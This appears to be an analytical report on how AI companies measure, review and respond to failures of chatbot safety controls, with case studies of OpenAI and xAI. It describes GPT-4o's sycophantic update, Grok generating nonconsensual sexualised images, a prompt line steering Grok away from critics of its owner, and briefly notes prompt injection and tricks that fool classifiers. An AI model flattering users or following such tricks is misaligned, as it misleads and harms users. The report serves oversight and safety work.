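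Counts also depend on what a company looks for and how many people it has looking. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. Users were having conversations that involved self-harm and distress, but few would have appeared in the team's totals. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages. A company that doubled such a team would probably confirm more cases even if users behaved the same.

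### Estimating missed violations

To find out whether a control works, a company has to estimate how many violations the control missed by reading a sample of conversations that nobody flagged. In the earlier example of a product with 10 million conversations a day, the classifier catches 9,000 of the 10,000 daily violations. The other 1,000 are among about 9.94 million unflagged conversations. A reviewer who reads 10,000 of these at random will find one violation on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. If she finds one, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 25 to 5,500.

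*Needle in a Haystack* (2020) gives a formula for the problem. If a company labels N conversations chosen at random from all its traffic, and a share ε of the traffic violates the policy, the variance of its estimate of recall, R, is roughly:

variance = R(1 − R) / (N × ε)

If recall is 0.9 and there is one violation in 1,000 conversations, estimating recall to within two percentage points takes about 860,000 labels. At four minutes per label, the reading would take more than 57,000 hours. If violations were half as common, the company would need twice as many labels.

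It can do better by using the classifier's scores to choose which conversations to review. OpenAI has said that when ChatGPT fails to block content it should have, the classifier has usually underestimated the content's severity. Many misses may therefore score just below the threshold. Suppose the 100,000 highest-scoring unflagged conversations contain 800 of the 1,000 missed violations, and reviewers read 5,000 conversations from this group and 5,000 from the rest.

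| Unflagged conversations | Number | Violations they hold | Found in a sample of 5,000 | What the company can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 800 | About 40 | 800 violations, give or take 250 |
| The rest | 9.84 million | 200 | Probably none | Anywhere from 0 to about 5,900 |

The last figure comes from a rule of thumb. If a sample of n conversations contains no violations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. Here that is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, and 0.06% of 9.84 million is about 5,900.

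A company that ignored this uncertainty would divide the 9,000 violations it caught by 9,800 and report a recall of 92%. But if the rest held another 5,900, recall would be 57%. The company can fairly say that its classifier catches more than half of violations, but not that recall has improved from 88% to 92% since last month, although a chart might show that increase. Reading 30,000 conversations from the rest and finding no violations would raise the lower figure to about 83%, but would take 2,000 hours.

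Score-based sampling gives an unbiased estimate only if the company corrects for some conversations being more likely to be selected than others. A conversation with ten times the usual chance of selection should count a tenth as much. With that correction, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Wei and colleagues tested the approach on 1.7 million news-site comments and found that, with the right settings, it needed as little as half the labelling that random sampling did.

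In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report larger gains at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. Their system chooses images by both the number of views and a risk score, which raised the share of violations in its samples six- to elevenfold. They also warn against relying too heavily on the scores. In a simulation, an extreme preference for high scores made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference. The sample then contained very few low-scoring images, each weighted so heavily that one violation among them could change the result substantially.

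### What automated labelling can add

A language model can read far more conversations than people can. OpenAI has used AI judges to check millions of conversations for faulty replies, and the judges found some that users didn't appear to have noticed. At Pinterest, automated labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human review, so a study that had been monthly or quarterly could run every day.

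The labeller's own mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues give this relationship:

measured prevalence = recall × true prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − true prevalence)

If 0.1% of conversations violate the policy, and the labeller has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it will report a prevalence of about 0.19%, nearly twice the real figure. The company can correct for this error, but only if it knows the false positive rate very precisely. If people check 5,000 allowed conversations and find five that the labeller wrongly flagged, the real false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.23%, and at the upper end every violation the labeller reported might be false.

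It is safer to have people read every conversation the labeller marks as a violation. Suppose the labeller reads 500,000 of the 9.84 million low-scoring conversations. It will mark about nine real violations and 500 harmless conversations, which people can check in 34 hours. Without that check, the company would estimate about 10,000 missed violations in this group. If it counts only the violations people confirm, and allows for the 10% that the labeller misses, the estimate falls to about 200, with a range of roughly 90 to 370. The company can then estimate that its classifier's recall is between about 86% and 93%.

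This range depends on the labeller having 90% recall in that group. If the words "sample data" fool both the labeller and the classifier, the company won't count either one's mistakes. Red-teamers should try known tricks on the labeller too, and the company should avoid using the same model for both jobs. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules, and specialists recheck the labels behind any suspicious jump in prevalence. A company should be equally suspicious of sudden improvements, which people are less inclined to question.

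### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, together with results for an updated version of GPT-5.

| Subject | Users in a given week | Messages | Fall in undesired replies, according to clinicians | Good replies in automated tests, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
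| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

OpenAI estimated the shares of users and messages from real traffic, using definitions that clinicians had reviewed. It called this an initial analysis and said the figures might change materially as its methods improved. Some people appear in more than one row.

OpenAI acknowledges some false positives but gives neither their rate nor a margin of error. This matters most for psychosis and mania, where the estimate is one message in 10,000. If the system flagged one harmless message in 20,000, about half the messages it counted would be false alarms. The system may also have missed people who hid their distress or described it in unusual ways, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

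Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that the small percentages concealed large numbers of people. With more than 800 million weekly users, they came to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million (0.15%) with signs of suicidal planning. A crisis service needs to know how many people might call, while an engineer comparing two months needs the percentage, because the number of people rises as the product grows. By February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. The same 0.15% would then have been 1.35 million people, even if users felt no different and the model behaved the same way.

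The evidence that replies improved is stronger than the evidence on how common distress is, but it has weaknesses too. Clinicians compared more than 1,800 replies and preferred the new model's to GPT-4o's, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The automated tests compared the new model with the previous GPT-5 instead, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. For emotional reliance, the share of bad replies fell by 94% in the automated test, by an estimated 80% in real traffic and by 42% according to clinicians. Part of the gap may come from the different comparisons. Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained the model with the same written guides it used to grade the automated tests, which may have improved its results on those tests more than its ratings from clinicians.

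Newer figures don't settle these questions. In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe replies on tests spanning several conversations had improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others, but it gave no new estimate of prevalence. In October, it published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to ifeng's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), which relays Reuters, teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and nearly half stopped or paused within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Some would have stopped anyway, so to measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI would have to compare teenagers who got one with similar teenagers who didn't.

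### Six measures and who should produce them

A company needs only a few regular measures, as long as people with no stake in the result produce or check them. In this proposal, measurement analysts do most of the statistical work. They report to the head of safety and don't build or run any controls.

| Measure | Definition | Who produces it | Who should not grade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Violating conversations as a share of all conversations | Measurement analysts | Engineers who maintain the controls |
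| Recall | Violations caught as a share of all estimated violations | Measurement analysts | The classifier's engineers and the harm lead who chose its threshold |
| Over-refusal | Allowed requests refused, as a share of all allowed requests | Measurement analysts, with labels from policy specialists | The team that trained the model to refuse |
| Successful appeals | Decisions overturned as a share of appeals decided | Operations | The reviewer who made the original decision |
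| Time from discovery to fix | Days from the first report until the repair passes a retest | Red team | Engineers responsible for the repair |
| Recurring findings | Closed findings that reappear within a year, as a share of all closed findings | Engineers, from regression tests | The engineers who made the repairs and the red-teamers who closed the findings |

Each estimate should come with its range and sample size. The analysts should also break prevalence and recall down by language and harm.

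Over-refusal is much easier to estimate than recall because the company can see every refusal. If the product refuses 20,000 requests a day and specialists judge 300 of a random sample of 500 to be allowed, the total is about 12,000 mistaken refusals, give or take 900. That would be about 0.12% of allowed requests in the product with 10 million conversations. The analysts should count requests that a classifier blocked as well as those the model declined, since the user gets no answer either way.

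Average repair time can mislead if the company counts only finished repairs. Suppose engineers fix eight findings in five days each and leave two difficult ones open for 200 days. The average for finished repairs is five days, but the average time open across all ten findings is already 44 days. A manager who sees only the five-day average would think the team was doing well, and engineers would improve that average by leaving hard problems alone.

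Operations can calculate the share of appeals that succeed from its own records, but someone outside the team should recheck a sample of the appeals, because a low success rate may mean either that reviewers make few mistakes or that they are not reversing the ones they make.

A small deployer won't have measurement analysts, but it could ask an engineer from another product to draw the sample and a policy writer to label it without knowing which version of the classifier handled each case. That would take a few days each quarter and remove much of the temptation to grade the controls generously.

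### How targets change behaviour

People who have to meet a target may find ways to improve the number without improving the product, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. In content safety this can happen without dishonesty, because so many of the numbers depend on definitions and judgement.

A policy team with a target for reducing prevalence can meet it by narrowing a definition. If the self-harm rule no longer covers advice on hiding injuries, prevalence falls at once, although the chatbot gives exactly the same replies. The new rule might even have a sensible justification. Similarly, an operations team with a target for reducing successful appeals can meet it by upholding doubtful bans, and engineers can raise recall by lowering a threshold. It therefore makes sense to pair any recall target with a limit on over-refusal, and to have someone outside the team approve any change to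 a definition.

Pinterest uses prevalence in its teams' goals, but its staff don't remove content based on the labels made for measurement. If they did, they could remove the sampled images and leave similar ones elsewhere, and the sample would no longer represent the site.

A chatbot company can't follow this rule completely, because a sample may include a conversation with someone planning an attack. Analysts should pass such a case to operations immediately, but still count it as one the controls missed. They should also keep the conversations used for measurement out of the classifier's training data, as with any test set.

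Targets are most dangerous when bonuses depend on them. Managers can still ask a team to explain a poor result, and can read twenty of the conversations behind it. They would often learn more about what to repair this way than from a more precise measurement.

### What outsiders can check

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation, but, as Wei and colleagues point out, it doesn't define accuracy. Accuracy usually means the share of all decisions that are correct. The classifier that catches 90% of violations in the running example makes 50,950 mistakes in 10 million decisions, so its accuracy is about 99.5%. A classifier that flagged nothing would make only 10,000 mistakes and have an accuracy of 99.9%.

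Wei and colleagues found much the same with a simple filter that removed comments containing any of ten keywords. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments. They argue that companies should report precision and recall rather than accuracy, and warn that companies allowed to choose their own measure could publish whichever makes them look best. Publishing prevalence would also help, because an outsider could combine it with the total volume of content and the number of correct removals to calculate recall, as long as all the figures used the same definition and period. In 2023 Wei and colleagues knew of only three companies that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

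Even a median response time can need careful reading. In its EU report for 2025, OpenAI calculates a category's median as the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each subcategory received. If one subcategory had 1,000 reports with a median of one hour, and two others had five reports each with medians of 50 and 60 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours, although nearly every user had waited far less. With different numbers, the same method could hide a long wait. OpenAI also cautions that figures may not be comparable between companies or years.

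Readers of a company's safety report can check whether definitions have changed, whether totals have a denominator, and whether the company reports what it missed. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026 and the effectiveness of its safeguards, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). Outsiders can judge that effectiveness only if OpenAI publishes its sampling method, error ranges and estimates of missed violations alongside the number of actions it took.

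Outside researchers can also test the product directly. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI introduced its teen mode in August 2026, more than 4,000 in all. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and takes money from industry, including makers of products it evaluates, but says it has full editorial independence. The assessment's before-and-after design is good because it keeps the prompts and account types the same, although OpenAI may have changed other things in those weeks.

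The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, judged 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children harmful, and 82% when testers used simple tricks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). Neither number estimates how common harmful replies are in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately chose dangerous subjects. Such replies could be rare overall and still be common when a child asks about self-harm, which is when the safeguards matter most.

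Outsiders have trouble working out why a control failed. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied, ifeng reports, that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. The institute answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of the test accounts had received a timely alert. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing when alerts became active on the test accounts and whether its classifiers flagged the conversations. For parents, the delay is itself a fault, because a teenager may need help in the first few hours.

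## Approving changes and responding to failures

Even a company that measures its controls well has to approve each change before it knows how the change will work in ordinary use. It can limit the damage from a mistake by reviewing each change, releasing it to a few users first and being ready to withdraw it quickly.

### What each function brings to a release review

Suppose three changes are waiting for approval: a new model, a feature that lets users upload photographs, and a line in the system prompt that tells the model to ask what a large batch of reviews is for. The table is a proposal for what each function should contribute to the decision.

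| | New model | Photograph uploads | One line in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Test results for each subject, with an explanation of any that got worse | Rules and labelled examples for requests made in pictures | Confirmation that the line agrees with the usage policy |
| Engineering | Classifiers retrained for the model, and a rehearsed return to the old one | Evidence that the classifiers can read text in a photograph, and a switch that turns uploads off | Old and new wording, with regression tests and over-refusal rates for both |
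| Operations | A forecast of flags and appeals | Reviewers trained on image cases | A note to support staff if users will notice a difference |
| Red-teaming | Attacks over several weeks, including long conversations | Attacks that use pictures | Twenty minutes of trying to misuse the line |
| Who can block | Head of safety | Head of safety | Harm lead |
| Rough time needed | Weeks | One or two weeks | One or two hours |

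The product executive approves the model and the feature. An engineer who didn't write the prompt edit can approve it, unless the harm lead objects. If prompt edits needed approval at the same meeting as new models, engineers would probably save them up and release ten at once, and nobody could then tell which edit had caused a fault.

A short review of system prompt edits is still worthwhile. Claude Fable 5.1's replies about suicide depended heavily on its system prompt, and a careless edit to such a prompt could do more damage than many model updates.

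Each function should also list what it did not test, because others at the meeting may take silence for approval. If the red team tested handwriting only in English, the product executive needs to know that before launch.

She may decide to launch anyway. The record of that exception needs a signature and an expiry date, like any accepted risk, and should also include the missing test, the reason for not waiting and any temporary protection. It should specify what result would make the company withdraw the feature, because people who have just launched something can usually find a reason to delay withdrawing it. If nobody has run the Spanish handwriting test by the expiry date, uploads could switch off automatically for Spanish-speaking users.

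### Anthropic's computer-use tool

Anthropic changed its computer-use tool before releasing it to customers, as a result of its review. The company normally tests a new model on clear violations of its usage policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Claude models grade the replies and people check the grading. For cyberattacks and weapons, Anthropic also works with governments and other companies to test how much the model would help an attacker and how well the safeguards work.

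Testers who looked only at written replies could easily have missed the spam problem in the computer-use tool. A chatbot that writes an advertisement does limited harm, but one that can also operate a browser might send it to thousands of people. Along with its new spam detection, Anthropic added protections against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of the model.

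In any feature review, it is useful to ask for a way to disable the tool for a single account, so that staff can stop one suspected spammer without taking the tool away from everyone else. The case is good evidence that a review can find a problem in time, but weaker evidence that the remedy worked, because Anthropic hasn't published how much spam got through afterwards or how long the extra work took.

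### Staged release and rollback

Engineers can release models and features in stages, as they do with classifiers, but each stage has to last long enough to show whether the new version is causing problems. Suppose 1% of users have the new version and make eight serious complaints a day, while an equal group on the old version makes five. After one day, the difference could easily be due to chance. After a week, the totals are 56 and 35, and chance would produce a gap that large or larger about one time in thirty.

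An early release won't show the company how the new version responds to teenagers or people who have recently mentioned suicide if they are left out, even though leaving them out seems kinder. Simulated conversations can provide some of this information before the version is released to everyone.

To roll back a model, engineers have to restore the prompt, classifiers and thresholds that went with it, and they need enough servers still set up to run it. They should practise the rollback before launch. A rollback can't recall text or images that users have already received, so a feature that publishes its output to strangers should have smaller release stages and longer waits between them than one whose output stays private.

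### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had pre-release tests, a trial with users and a way to roll back when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update still made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

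During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies by combining several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh information. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

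Before the launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of skills and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. The group seemed to like it, but people often like being agreed with, so a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same misleading result more precisely.

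Some expert testers, employees who spent time talking to the model, warned that it "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style, although staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

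OpenAI had clear rules against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model spec has an entire section on avoiding it. The failure was partly one of handover, because nobody had turned that section into a test that a new model had to pass. Release reviewers could catch such gaps by listing every rule in the spec beside the test that covers it, which would have made the missing sycophancy test hard to overlook.

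The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they had to keep the service stable.

OpenAI made its first repair two days after the full release, which is fast, especially over a weekend, but it did most of its monitoring after everyone already had the update. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the failure. If the release had paused at 10% of users for those two days, the update might have reached around 50 million of them, and OpenAI would still have had plenty of complaints to review.

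Fortune also reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he believed were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and found wording that could have caused the flattery. OpenAI attributes the flattery to training. The difference between the prompts does not show that the wording was the cause, because OpenAI edited the prompt as a first repair and the two versions would have differed whatever the cause.

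OpenAI promised several changes to its process. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release review and said it would give some updates to volunteers first. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

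These are the right changes, but the public list doesn't include owners, dates, or who may block a launch because a model feels wrong. OpenAI did follow up on at least part of the problem. By October 2025 it was publishing test results on users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, a subject it had been researching in April but had left out of release review.

### A one-line change to Grok's prompt

OpenAI concluded from the episode that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". An earlier incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed that one sentence in a system prompt can greatly change a chatbot's behavior. In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that someone had added an instruction to its system prompt to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

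xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his view the system was "working as it should", because xAI lets users read Grok's prompts.

Publishing the prompts helped here, and a company that hides its prompts might have taken much longer to find the edit. But users found it only after it had started to affect answers. A colleague asked to approve the line would probably have asked why a chatbot should ignore criticism of its owner. Automated checks would have been less likely to detect the problem, because an answer that leaves out some sources can look harmless.

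A company can easily set up its software to reject any prompt edit that a second person hasn't approved. The software should also record who wrote and who approved each edit, and alert the engineer on call if the live prompt differs from the approved one.

### How to respond to an incident

Suppose the photograph feature has been live for a month when a crisis charity emails the company at nine on a Saturday evening. The charity says a teenager sent the chatbot a picture of her diary, and the reply described a method of self-harm.

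**Detection** depends on that email reaching someone who can act on it. The support worker who opens it should be able to call the engineer on duty without asking a manager first. The team will learn of other incidents from a failed regression test, a sudden change in the number of flags or a reviewer who sees the same strange reply three times.

The engineer then sets the severity based on how bad the harm could be, how many people it could reach and whether it is still happening. A possible serious injury from an ongoing fault belongs at the top level, where the company wakes people up. If she is unsure, she should choose the higher level, because she can lower it an hour later and people will only have lost some sleep.

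One person, the incident lead, now assigns tasks, makes decisions and keeps a timestamped log. The lead shouldn't also repair the classifier, since people absorbed in a technical problem tend to lose track of everything else. Without a single lead, one engineer may switch uploads off while another switches them back on to run a test. An executive who joins the call can ask questions, but should formally take over as lead before giving orders, so that everyone knows whose instructions to follow.

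**The team should contain a failure before diagnosing it.** The lead can turn uploads off for everyone within minutes and turn some of them back on when she knows more. Before anyone changes anything else, engineers should save the logs, the prompt and the version numbers, or they may never find out what happened.

A trained member of staff should first try to notify the teenager through the charity. The lead also has to tell support staff, any deployers that use the feature and sometimes the public. Legal deadlines for telling regulators vary between countries, so she needs a list of them prepared in advance. The first message can be short, as long as it states what the company knows, what it is still checking and when it will write again.

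Suppose engineers discover that a software update broke the step that extracts text from photographs, so the classifier received no text from them. The engineers fix the step, a red-teamer repeats her full test, and uploads resume in stages.

Within about two weeks, someone who didn't lead the response should write a review of what people knew at each point and why their decisions made sense to them at the time. If its purpose is to find a culprit, the next engineer who breaks something will be slower to report it. The review should still record who recommended what, a question that has become a central dispute in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

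Every action in the review needs an owner, a date and a way to tell when it is finished. "Improve monitoring" has none of these. A better version would be "By 30 June, the image engineer will set up an hourly test that sends five photographs through the live classifier and raises an alarm if it misses one." Because interest in an incident usually fades before the work is done, the head of safety should see a list of overdue actions each month.

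The table shows how the four functions could share the response.

| | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Confirm whether the replies break the rule and advise on severity | Write temporary instructions for reviewers | Correct any unclear rule and add cases to the reference set |
| Engineering | Switch off the feature and save the evidence | Find the cause and build a repair | Add alarms and remove temporary fixes |
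| Operations | Look for users in immediate danger | Search for similar cases and answer complaints | Correct wrong decisions and report how many people the fault affected |
| Red-teaming | Reproduce the fault | Try to get around the containment | Retest the repair and look for the same fault in other features |

### Grok and the sexualised images

In December 2025, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, the social network Musk also controls, so that anyone with an account could make AI pictures. A user could tag Grok under a stranger's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly. By the end of the month, people were using it to undress women in photos without their consent.

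*Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, by Gold for CNN, reported that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January. Of the images of people, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similar clothing, and 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

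Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin of the Washington Post reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. From spring 2025 onwards, one person who worked on Grok's image generator often saw requests to undress someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, an X post about the problem got more than 27 million views.

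The company was badly placed to act on these warnings. X's safety staff had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact, and Gold's sources said they had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. X's filters mainly looked for known images of child sexual abuse, which a picture Grok had just made wouldn't match. xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. That team's job was to prevent major harms such as cyberweapons, so others may have worked on image safety. But three senior safety and model-behaviour staff, including the head of product safety, announced their departures shortly before the surge.

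Much of this comes from anonymous current and former employees, and neither xAI nor X answered the Post's detailed questions. Devin Kim, a former engineer, has made similar complaints under his own name. He alleges in a lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025, before a safety presentation he was due to give to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

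xAI's written policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. As with GPT-4o, the company had a rule against the behaviour and released a product that broke it.

On 1 January, an xAI employee responded to a complaint on X by saying the team was "looking into further tightening" its guardrails. X removed some images and suspended some accounts, but Grok kept producing more images. The Center's estimate of 3 million images covers 11 days. If Grok made them at a steady rate, about 2 million came on or after 1 January. Turning off image editing that day would have prevented most of them.

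X and xAI introduced the restrictions piecemeal. X limited image generation to paying accounts, and critics accused it of charging for the abuse. Late on 14 January, xAI restricted image editing for all Grok users, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). X said it would block pictures of real people in revealing clothing where such pictures were illegal. The Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app.

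The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the changes covered the public Grok account but not the Grok assistant on X, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make swimwear images of real people the next morning. On 3 February, Reuters reported that nine of its journalists had tested Grok privately with clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok still produced sexualised images, even when the journalists told it that the person pictured had not consented (Gairola, 2026, *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs*). An incident lead could have prevented much of this by listing every way to reach the image editor and having a red-teamer try each one after every restriction.

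Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images" from Grok. He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" might sometimes cause unexpected results, and that xAI fixed such bugs immediately. He warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, Engadget).

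Users who make such images are responsible for them, but hacking explains little of what happened, because AI Forensics found that many requests used ordinary words such as "remove" and "bikini". Two weeks passed between the xAI employee's reply and the wider restrictions, so the company did not fix the problem immediately. Musk also left out children in underwear or sexual poses when he remarked on naked images.

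Regulators have concentrated on what X did before the launch. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to the service. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to PPC Land, the Commission is examining whether X prepared and sent a special risk report before adding Grok's functions.

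X's annual risk reports to the EU were little help, because a review can't catch faults in a feature it leaves out. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, and in June Canada's privacy watchdog found that Grok had broken privacy law (Mullick, 2026, *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*). In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). By October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).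 The Commission's investigation was still open in early December.

After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs, including one to build models that detect abuse and threats to child safety. Filling that role in November, before the scandal, would have been more useful.

### Does review slow useful releases?

Review takes time, and the controls it leads to can cause further delay. Adler told CNN that a company can build guardrails to check whether an image contains a child, but that they can slow replies, use more computing power and sometimes reject harmless requests. One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok.

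xAI may even have gained from moving fast. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, the Post reported, citing the research firm Sensor Tower. The scandal itself brought Grok a lot of attention, though, and downloads don't show how many people kept using the app. The figure also leaves out what the investigations and lawsuits will cost.

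The GPT-4o case suggests that a little more review would have caused little delay. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year, or one every ten weeks. Taking a week to investigate the testers' doubts would have held up one update slightly, and other staff could have kept working on the next. Instead, OpenAI had to start withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release, and users lost any improvements it contained.

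Delay does much more harm when the change repairs a safety control. If a classifier has stopped detecting threats, an engineer should be able to install a tested fix at once and have a colleague review it the next morning.

None of these companies has published how many days review adds to a typical release or how many faults it prevents, so it isn't known whether review generally justifies the delay. A company could start to find out for its own releases by recording how long each one waited, what the review changed and which faults appeared afterwards. After thirty releases, it would know which checks regularly cause delay without changing anything. It should be more cautious about dropping checks for rare disasters, because these may justify the delay even if they find nothing for years.

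## What laws, standards and supplier contracts require

A company can quietly drop a review that slows its launches unless a law or contract requires it. Legislators rarely wrote such rules with the four functions in mind, but the rules settle some questions a company would otherwise decide for itself, such as who is accountable for safety, how often someone must check the controls and how soon the company must report a failure.

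### Which chatbots the laws cover

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties for those that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to that group as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). As of December 2026, the extra duties apply to X and Google Search, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

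Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a search, and it is an open question whether the chat function counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. The answer matters for the self-harm rule, because a teenager could talk to ChatGPT for an hour about a character's injuries without triggering a search.

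The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has refused to sign. The safety and security chapter mainly covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and large-scale manipulation, so little of it applies to fake reviews.

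Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, covers search services, including chatbots that search the web, and services on which users share content with one another. It did not originally cover chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

California has two laws on companion chatbots. The first, SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for purposes such as customer service are exempt, but a general chatbot that remembers its users could easily fit the definition.

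Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits the time minors can spend with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The summary in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* doesn't describe it as urgent legislation, so under California's usual timetable it takes effect in January 2027 at the earliest. The federal Take It Down Act sets a deadline for removing intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones.

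China's national standard for generative AI services is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is a recommended standard, not a law, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because it supports the official registration of public AI services.

| What the rule fixes | Provision | Who is covered | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
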